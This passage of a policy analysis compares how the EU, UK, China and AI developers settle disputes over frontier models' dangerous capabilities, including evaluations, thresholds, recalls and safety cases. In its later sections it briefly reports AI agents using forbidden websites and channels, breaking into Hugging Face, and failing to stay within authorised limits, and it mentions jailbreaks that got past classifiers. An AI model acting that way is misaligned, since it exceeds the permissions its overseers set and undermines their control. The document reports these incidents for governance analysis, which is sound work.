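Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Most of the relevant companies have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and can rely on it to show that they comply. A company that follows neither the Code nor a European standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" under *Article 55, EU AI Act*.

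The Code's safety and security chapter recognises the "important role" of the precautionary principle, particularly where "the lack or quality of scientific data" prevents a complete assessment. It uses the principle only to support a recommendation that companies consider where AI research and adoption are heading when they identify risks. It doesn't require companies to withhold a model whenever the evidence is incomplete, but they must find the risks acceptable, with a safety margin, before they release it.

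The chapter also lets a company skip some testing, including tests by outside evaluators, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin. A model that completed 8 percentage points more of a set of attack tasks than its predecessor would not qualify, which guards against risk that builds up over successive releases.

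A company can seldom use a rival's model as the reference, because it has to know the reference model's design and safeguards in detail. The reference model must also either have passed the Code's risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. Anthropic's argument that other models could find the flaws in Amazon's report would therefore not have excused Fable 5 from testing in the EU, although it would still have been relevant to how much harm the jailbreak could do.

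### From a suspicion to an evaluation

Suppose a company sells a model like Fable 5 in the EU, and a business partner tells the AI Office that it has found a jailbreak. The Commission can look into the report on its own initiative or act on a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, but it has to set out the facts and its reasons. An alert also requires a simple majority of the panel's members, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so at least 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The provider gets no hearing at this stage, which seems acceptable because an alert restricts nothing and the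 Commission doesn't have to act on it.

The AI Office would probably begin by asking the provider for documents. It only has to show that it needs the information to check compliance, not that the model is dangerous. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the provider must answer.

If the answers are insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 of the EU AI Act after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It must give reasons when it requests access, and the European Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing.

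In July, the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which clarified how far that access can go. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for the model's parameters, its source code, the computers that host it and every kind of access that the provider's own staff have. Providers may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set a minimum speed for the service. It can also make a provider turn off logs that would record what the testers did.

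Testers with this much access could run the model with and without its safeguards, and so test what it can do separately from what users can get it to do. Turning off the logs would also make it harder for a developer to train its next model to pass the same tests.

The Commission may have trouble finding independent testers. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, and the provider under evaluation can object to the appointment. Much of the expertise is inside the companies, so a very strict reading of independence would leave few candidates. The AI Office has held a workshop on the problem and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

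### Orders to change or withdraw a model

*Article 93* lets the European Commission require a provider to reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The burden now shifts to the Commission. The standard is clearly higher than the panel's "reason to suspect", but it doesn't seem to require proof that harm is more likely than not.

The same article lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it attaches the words "serious and substantiated concern" only to the milder power. A recall has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court probably wouldn't let the Commission recall a model on weaker evidence than the milder power requires, even though the text, read literally, might allow it. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and a recall is hard to justify if a new classifier would be enough.

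The provider's right to a hearing comes from EU product law, which the Act applies to AI models (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*). *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires officials to state the exact grounds for a measure and normally to give the company at least 10 working days to respond before they take it. In an emergency they can act first, but they must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

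The Commission could therefore act about as fast as the US Commerce Department did in June. But it would have to tell the company exactly why it was acting, which Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did not do.

The AI Office can also negotiate with the provider before the Commission orders anything. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission may make the provider's promises binding and close the matter. For example, it could have made Anthropic's new classifier a legal commitment. That would have left a formal decision on record, unlike the American talks.

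The July regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. The Commission needs only a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the company appears at first examination to have broken the Act. Evidence of danger isn't enough unless it also points to a breach, such as a failure to reduce a known risk.

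A provider might challenge the power to impose emergency bans. The Commission adopted the regulation under two articles that let it set the details of evaluations and of proceedings for fines, but neither mentions such bans. No court appears to have considered the question.

### Fines and appeals

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only if it finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Violations include refusing to give testers access and ignoring an order to withdraw a model.

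Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the rest of the evidence in full if they promise not to share it, even with the provider. This is a good way to handle evidence that is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, because someone on the provider's side can still check it.

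But the arrangement doesn't cover the internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel, so a company may never learn how the panel's members disagreed. It also applies only to fines, so a provider facing a recall would have to rely on the stated grounds and on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives a general right to see one's own file.

The EU's Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act, according to the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 169*). The court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. When it reviews a technical judgement, it normally looks for clear errors and doesn't redo the science.

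An appeal also doesn't automatically suspend a decision. When Pfizer challenged the EU's ban on its antibiotic, the court refused in June 1999 to suspend the ban and didn't rule on the case until September 2002. An AI model would be obsolete by then, so the hearing before the decision matters more to a developer than the appeal.

### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so he probably has first-hand knowledge of the requests.

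According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission has not named the recipients, although one of its vice-presidents, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that the first set went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

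On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for AI companies to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. The incidents involved OpenAI's agents, some of which had used websites and communication channels that the company's rules forbade, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

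The Commission told reporters that it was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. It evidently had strong legal powers before it had all the equipment needed to use them. The scientific panel was also just getting started, and first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It is unclear whether the panel has issued any alerts.

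The Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation, an order or a fine against a model provider under these powers. Nobody yet knows how much evidence it will require for a "serious and substantiated concern".

### Influence without legal powers in Britain

When the British government set up UK AISI in 2023, it said the institute was not a regulator and its tests would not certify any model as safe. The institute has the most influence when it tests a model before release, because the developer can still fix what the testers find. In September 2025 OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to changes. OpenAI had commercial reasons to describe the work favourably, but reports of specific weaknesses are useful to a developer even if it has no legal duty to read them.

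UK AISI's published results inform people who don't have their own access to the models. For example, its estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones would help any government work out how much time a restriction could gain. Its staff also advise ministers directly. But Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act's recall power, so a minister who received an alarming report would mostly have to persuade the company to act.

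UK AISI issues no rulings, so neither side bears a burden of proof and there is nothing to appeal. A company that considers a result unfair can dispute it publicly or withhold its next model from UK AISI. The second option gives UK AISI a reason to avoid offending developers, although there is no evidence that it has softened a finding.

### When Washington asked to go first

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays Politico's account, from unnamed sources, that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model because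 "they're American companies".

Neither company had answered Kelly's questions when his article appeared. He describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to UK AISI. It is unclear whether the institute has since received the models.

The reported request was only for a delay, but UK AISI lost most of the benefit of early testing. Once the models were on sale, its staff could presumably use them as customers do, but they could not influence the original release or test versions without safeguards.

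Voluntary access had been unreliable before. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should help test their models before release. The following April, Politico reported that most had not yet let the British institute do so. The companies were the obstacle then, but in 2026 a company willing to give access could still hold back because its own government asked it to.

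A British law could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but an American developer might then face contradictory demands from the British and American governments. The Commission could run into the same conflict, though it can at least threaten a fine.

### What China's review tests

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that covers most public chatbots. The measures don't apply to developers that offer no service to the public in mainland China. It is less clear how they apply to a company that only publishes a model's parameters.

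The filing is formally a registration but in practice works much like a licence. The company assesses its own service or hires somebody to do it, and officials then examine the results and may run their own tests. The company bears the burden of proof, because it has to satisfy the officials before it launches.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has set out China's basic requirements since November 2025. It developed from a technical document, TC260-003, which the country's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. The earlier document listed 31 risks, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. None was specifically about finding software flaws or making pathogens. Companies had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and their model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample.

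TC260-003 also required tests for both kinds of error. A model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. That design is sensible, but the questions it should answer covered subjects such as Chinese history, culture and the political system, so a model could pass while refusing every request to repair a program.

The document told companies to pay close attention to the danger that people might use AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test or pass mark for either. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, describes these dangers more fully. It warns, for instance, that extremists could use AI to acquire knowledge about weapons. But the framework is guidance, and it sets no capability level at which a developer must withhold a model.

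China regulates discovered software flaws more strictly than the models that find them. Under rules in force since September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. Nobody may share details of an undisclosed flaw with a foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher who finds a flaw with an AI model can therefore warn the foreign company that wrote the software, but not a foreign hospital that runs it.

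These rules apply whatever tool the researcher used, so officials don't have to decide how capable a model is. They also create a danger, because the government learns about flaws before anyone has repaired them. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the reporting rules had probably helped state-backed Chinese hackers find new flaws to exploit. The US National Security Agency has a similar conflict of interest.

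### How disagreements end in China

Very little is public about disputes between Chinese regulators and developers. The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of services that have completed the filing, but not their assessments or the names of companies that failed. Separate 2022 rules on algorithm filing give officials 30 working days to decide. If officials reject a filing because its documents are incomplete, they must explain why, but only to the applicant.

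In principle, a company could ask a higher authority to reconsider a refusal, or sue under China's Administrative Litigation Law. No developer is publicly known to have done either over a model's capabilities. Companies probably change their models and apply again, since a lawsuit would be slow and they need the regulator's goodwill for the next release.

The public record doesn't show whether any Chinese authority examined GLM-5.3's hacking ability before Zhipu released it, what officials thought of the American findings afterwards, or whether officials and Zhipu disagreed about the release. Regulators can suspend a public service that breaks the rules, but they can't suspend the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have downloaded.

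| | EU | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The provider; the AI Office or its appointed experts can test too | The developer; UK AISI if the developer gives it access | The company or a firm it hires; officials can also test |
| Who bears the burden? | The provider on classification and compliance; the Commission for orders and fines | Nobody, because UK AISI makes no binding decisions | The company, before launch |
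| Are reasons published? | The provider must receive them; publication is not guaranteed | UK AISI publishes some results; developers explain their own decisions | Lists of approved services, without reasons |
| What remedy exists? | A hearing, which may come afterwards in an emergency, and review by the EU courts | None needed against UK AISI; a developer can dispute its findings publicly | Reconsideration or a lawsuit in principle; no known case about a model's capabilities |

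## How do developers decide about their own models?

Outside China, the developer is usually the only one who makes a formal decision about a model before it goes on sale. According to Raman and colleagues, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to define the level at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without further protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers that have published such policies.

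The procedure is much the same at the leading companies:

1. The company describes in advance a capability that would be dangerous without extra protections, such as helping someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon.
2. Its staff, often with outside testers, measure how close a new model comes to that level.
3. An internal body or officer reviews the results and recommends safeguards.
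4. Senior executives decide whether to release the model.
5. The company publishes a system card, which reports the tests and describes the safeguards.

Outsiders usually see the evidence only at the last step, when the model is already on sale or about to be.

### Who decides, and what outsiders review

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board and a trust must also approve | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from a Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
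| What triggers protections? | A judgement that the model has reached a threshold, based on tests, expert opinion and experience of using it | A "High" rating triggers them before release; a "Critical" rating triggers them during development too | An "alert threshold" triggers a closer look; reaching the dangerous level itself requires a safety case |
| What must outsiders review? | A heavily redacted risk report on a model that can automate AI research, or any risk report if the trust asks | Nothing automatically; the company can commission outside tests and opinions | Nothing automatically; outside experts take part "as needed" |

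None of the three companies needs an outsider's agreement to release a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has the most detailed rules on outside review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they receive an almost complete version of the report and publish their criticisms. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the capability level that makes a review compulsory "a very high bar". An outside firm also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, which is useful but doesn't test whether Anthropic's conclusions were right.

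OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's own leaders. The group evaluates whether safeguards are sufficient but only makes recommendations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company can't deploy a model rated High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and the company decides what is sufficient.

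Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) says least about who is responsible. A newsletter commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's governance section thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement. For instance, if a model passes an alert threshold but staff think it is still far from the dangerous level, they may respond by changing the threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold was too sensitive, but nobody outside the company has to agree that it was.

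Rivals' models also affect the decision. Google DeepMind measures uplift against a world without generative AI, and OpenAI's biology threshold measures it against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release can't make a dangerous capability look harmless. But when Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may take into account that a similar public model has weak safeguards. Anthropic allows this argument too, but its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on it. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they choose some of its directors. Requiring this approval is a good rule because the argument is sometimes correct but also tempting to use.

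### When a company "cannot rule out" danger

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require "an affirmative case" that a model was far enough below a threshold. If the staff couldn't make that case, the protections applied, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

This "cannot rule out" rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to release the model without protections. It makes sense when the protections have small drawbacks compared with the possible harm, as with a classifier that blocks only a narrow range of biology questions.

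Anthropic first applied the rule in May 2025 to Claude Opus 4, which it released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used before. According to the model's system card, people with no AI help scored an average of 25% when they tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, while people using Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, an uplift of about 2.5-fold. Anthropic had calculated that uplift of up to 2.8-fold would keep the risk acceptable and that fivefold uplift would add significant risk.

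The result suggested that stricter protections were unnecessary, but the groups were small, and 2.5 was too close to 2.8 for Anthropic to be confident. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 gave an uplift of only 1.7, and Anthropic released it the same day under the old protections.

For Opus 4, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and classifiers that check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One of the security controls limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes the model's parameters harder to steal.

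Eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting past the safeguards, not from the few employees who might be able to steal the model. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just before having to meet it.

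In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out long tasks on its own virtual computer. The company treated it as High in biology, the level at which a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the product could do this and was acting as a precaution.

OpenAI had warned in June that its models were approaching the threshold, and its o3 model had already outscored expert virologists on a written test. A product that could also search the web and combine what it found might help a novice more than o3 did. But a written test doesn't show what a novice can do in a laboratory. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier picked out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model judged whether the answers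 were dangerous. The company could also ban users.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which participants could use o3 and Claude Opus 4, later provided some evidence about both decisions. But its main result was too uncertain to have let either company rule out substantial uplift.

**GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026.** OpenAI's next such decision was about hacking. On 7 August OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. A model reaches this level if it can do either of two things without human help:

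- find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems; or
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments, but it gave no scores. Its only caveat was that the results were preliminary. Testing directly whether a model meets the definition is very hard, because testers can't attack real power stations and practice networks usually lack defenders. OpenAI would have had to wait a long time for conclusive evidence.

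A Critical rating requires protections during development, so before release OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted the model's network access, strengthened the protection of the parameters and set up monitors that read the model's reasoning and can interrupt it. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements, so some of that work had been going on without them. The rule can protect people only once somebody runs the tests. Later that month, OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run of this kind and began preparing a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

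On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Two days after the rating, OpenAI began releasing to selected customers a version of Astra that it said refuses advanced cyber requests. The rating didn't stop the release, and most of the security work had begun 25 days earlier, when the evidence was still inconclusive.

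### Why Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was below the threshold

In June 2026 Anthropic made a close decision in the other direction. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model does not cross the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

These two statements are compatible because the threshold requires the model to substitute for scarce human experts, not just provide uplift. With the model's help, a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs would have to be able to develop and use a new weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred best specialists in the world. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 would make such a team faster and more likely to succeed but couldn't replace most of those specialists.

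The strongest evidence that the model could replace specialists came from a harmless stand-in task. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from an engineered fungus. Three specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

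Generalists took the top two places, but this doesn't prove that the model replaced expertise. All six teams had Mythos 5, so the exercise doesn't show whether the specialists would have won without it. If all six teams had been equally good, there would have been a one in five chance of the same result.

Mythos 5 also did well in tests of biological design. In one, it had to learn from data on some RNA sequences, predict how others would score and then design better ones. It beat at least three quarters of the 57 skilled people who took the same test, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than any of theirs. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from it called it the strongest model they had evaluated.

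Anthropic countered this mainly by citing two weaknesses in the model. It rarely proposed approaches that reviewers considered genuinely new, and it showed poor judgement about plans, sometimes carrying out requests after noticing that they were scientifically flawed. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had at least one critical gap. These weaknesses are relevant because a world-leading specialist is valuable largely for noticing that a plan won't work.

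Two of Anthropic's other arguments are weaker. It says that getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes scientific skill and skill with AI. That is reassuring about a lone amateur, but the threshold concerns a well-funded team, which could hire people with both. Anthropic also lists among the limitations that it couldn't test the model's designs in a laboratory. Those designs might work, so the lack of testing leaves the model's ability uncertain and doesn't show that it is weak.

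Anthropic also applied different burdens of proof to its two weapons thresholds. For known weapons, it says it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold unless there was "compelling evidence to the contrary". For novel weapons, it decided the threshold was uncrossed, although it calls the model "near the border" and thinks the model may already be able to replace top experts in a few areas. If it had applied the "cannot rule out" rule it used for Opus 4, it would probably have treated the novel weapons threshold as crossed on the same evidence.

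### The threshold had changed two weeks earlier

On 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Mythos 5, Anthropic rewrote this threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The new version requires the model to be able to substitute for experts, but it covers weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19.

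The change made the threshold harder to cross in one way and easier in another. By Anthropic's description, Mythos 5 would almost certainly have met the old requirement on help. It is less clear that the model would have met the one on damage, because Anthropic doesn't say in the system card whether the weapons could be far worse than COVID-19.

Anthropic (2026) said it revised the threshold to more closely track the threat it was worried about. That may be true, since replacing an expert is more specific than "significant" help. But the company was very probably testing Mythos 5 by then, and it hasn't shown that the results didn't influence the change. It could have removed most of the doubt by judging the model against both versions of the threshold.

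The decision that the model had not crossed the threshold made only a limited difference to users. Anthropic gave Fable 5 new classifiers that block advanced biology research, and it planned to offer Mythos 5's biological abilities only to vetted users. Its policy would have required much the same if the decision had gone the other way.

The decision mattered more for security against theft. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect models above the threshold with security good enough to stop most attacks by capable states. It admits that a determined state could have "a significant chance" of getting at Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the parameters. If Anthropic had declared the threshold crossed, it would have had to discuss in its next risk report whether it met its own standard, and it apparently did not. It would not have had to withdraw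 the model, because the recommendation isn't binding.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the evidence that makes this criticism possible. In September it again placed a new model, Mythos 5.1, below the threshold, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards.

### Was Mythos Preview too dangerous or well advertised?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected organisations that could use it to repair software. Supporters thought the company was giving up sales to give defenders a head start, while sceptics thought the restriction was very effective advertising, because corporate customers are impressed to hear that a product is too powerful to sell.

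A similar dispute had begun in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared that people would use it to produce propaganda and spam. Many researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. It released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 now looks harmless, which makes the sceptics seem right, but OpenAI had less evidence when it decided to withhold the model.

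The evidence for caution was much stronger for Mythos Preview. UK AISI, which had no commercial interest in the result, had found that the model was better at simulated attacks than any earlier one. GPT-5.5 equalled it on some benchmarks, but those had become so easy that they could no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

Anthropic's later behaviour doesn't establish its motives. It put a model of the same class on general sale in June, once it had classifiers to block dangerous requests, as a cautious company would. But a company trying to build demand might have done the same, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company short of computing power also gives up less by limiting a model to a few customers.

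Both motives were probably present, but a regulator doesn't have to separate them, because the restriction could be justified even if it also helped Anthropic's marketing. It was justified if the model gave attackers a large advantage that defenders needed time to prepare for, and the independent tests support that, at least for weakly defended networks.

### Which way do the incentives push?

Developers have a strong commercial incentive to conclude that a model hasn't crossed a capability threshold, because the protections required beyond it cost money, delay releases and annoy customers. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block more harmless requests than its earlier models' classifiers did. The company also blocks penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, until it has better ways to identify those professionals. Developers bear these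 burdens themselves, while most of the harm from a mistaken release would fall on other people.

A developer can also benefit commercially from describing its model as dangerous, because the claim attracts attention and may encourage regulation that smaller rivals can't afford. But it can get most of the publicity by announcing a danger without giving up any sales, so giving up sales is better evidence of sincere concern than anything it says.

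A company can also promote a model's strengths in one document and stress its weaknesses in another. The launch post, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reported that Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, had trained a model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* despite being 100 times smaller. The system card emphasised Mythos 5's lack of original ideas when explaining why it had not crossed the weapons threshold. Both descriptions may be accurate, but someone who read only one would be misled.

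Companies seem most willing to say that they "cannot rule out" a danger when they can provide the protections that this finding requires. Anthropic had prepared its ASL-3 safeguards before it released Opus 4, and OpenAI had described its biology safeguards a month before it released ChatGPT agent. Anthropic could not have provided the security recommended for the novel weapons threshold, and it decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed that threshold. These are only a few cases, and Astra fits the pattern less well because OpenAI had to interrupt its own work to protect it. But regulators should look closely at a finding that spares a company a requirement it couldn't have met.

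In February 2026, Anthropic dealt more openly with the problem of unreachable requirements by dropping its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The original 2023 policy implicitly required a pause in training in that situation, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a model that can automate AI research and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one.

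The argument about competitors has some force, because withdrawing one model does little good when others can do the same things. But the new promise reverses the burden of proof. The "cannot rule out" rule requires more protection when Anthropic is uncertain about a model, while the new promise lets Anthropic continue when it is uncertain about competitors, and companies rarely have clear evidence about their competitors' unreleased models. Google DeepMind likewise says its security recommendations will work only if the whole field adopts them, so each company can cite the others as a reason not to go first.

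The change also damaged trust. In the discussion of Holden Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always described the old policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing would put a company behind its competitors, and Anthropic withdrew its promise in that situation. The company says it would still "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, which leaves the decision to its executives.

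OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that executives sometimes hold back a finished model even when doing so loses revenue. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. However, after that summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents, another incident would also have been expensive. The reported problem was the model's behaviour rather than its skill at hacking or biology, so a threshold based only on those skills would not have caught it.

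## Which procedures would settle these disputes better?

A system card gives a developer's test results and its conclusion, but often doesn't explain how the results support the conclusion. This makes it hard for readers to judge how much a new finding, such as Amazon's jailbreak, weakens the conclusion.

### Safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer states a claim, argues for it, gives evidence for each step and answers rebuttals. A very short one for Fable 5 might have looked like this:

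- Claim: members of the public can't do significantly more damage to computer systems with Fable 5 than with the tools they already have.
- Argument: classifiers block dangerous requests, and weaker models can already do anything that gets past the classifiers.
- Evidence: thousands of hours of red-teaming found no universal jailbreak, and weaker models matched whatever testers did get out of Fable 5.
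- Rebuttal: Amazon has a technique that gets past the classifiers.

The rebuttal refutes the first half of the argument, so the claim depends on the second. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models supports the second half only for the simple flaws in Amazon's report. A safety case would therefore have shown officials on 12 June that the evidence lacked a test of whether the technique also worked on difficult flaws.

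Other industries have used safety cases for decades. In 1988, a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, and in response Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s. Most accounts say offshore safety improved afterward, but Britain changed other rules at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the safety cases contributed.

The main danger is that a developer can argue to a conclusion it has already chosen. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. An AI company with a launch date has an even stronger reason to make that kind of assumption. One protection is to have somebody outside the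 company write the rebuttals.

OpenAI moved towards safety cases on 29 September 2026, when it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines don't cover deployment, and OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star". That is weaker than a promise to stop training without one. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

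According to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the September guidelines include recorded dissents and approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Recorded dissents are valuable because they document rebuttals before anything goes wrong. But all three approvers work for OpenAI. Thezvi would also give the board and technical staff a veto, and doubts that completing the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

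A safety case can also fail because nobody thought of the right rebuttal. Before July, a safety case for OpenAI's cyber evaluations would probably have relied on the agents being isolated. After the agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said the incident showed why it should not rely on isolation alone.

Even a very good safety case leaves open how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean only that a system does not pose unacceptable risk.

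### Rules fixed before the test

Before anyone knows the outcome, officials and developers could agree on the test, the baseline and the result that would trigger action. Suppose they had agreed in May to test any jailbreak of Fable 5 on 20 hidden flaws, and that the baseline, the best weaker model, had a 5% chance of finding each one. Under the agreement, the government would restrict Fable 5 if testers using the jailbreak found five or more.

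If the jailbreak adds nothing to that 5% chance, and the flaws are independent, this rule would restrict the model by mistake only about 0.3% of the time. If the jailbreak raises the chance to 40%, the rule would miss the danger about 5% of the time. But if it raises the chance to 20%, four times the baseline, the rule would miss the danger 63% of the time. Both sides could see that weakness in advance and add more flaws to the test. After seeing the results, each side would be tempted to favour whichever trigger suited it.

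Medicine offers some evidence that fixing the measure in advance matters. Researchers running large, publicly funded American trials of heart disease treatments began registering their main outcomes in advance around 2000. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 that 17 of 30 such trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published afterwards. Other things also changed, but the drop suggests that some earlier researchers had picked the outcome that looked best.

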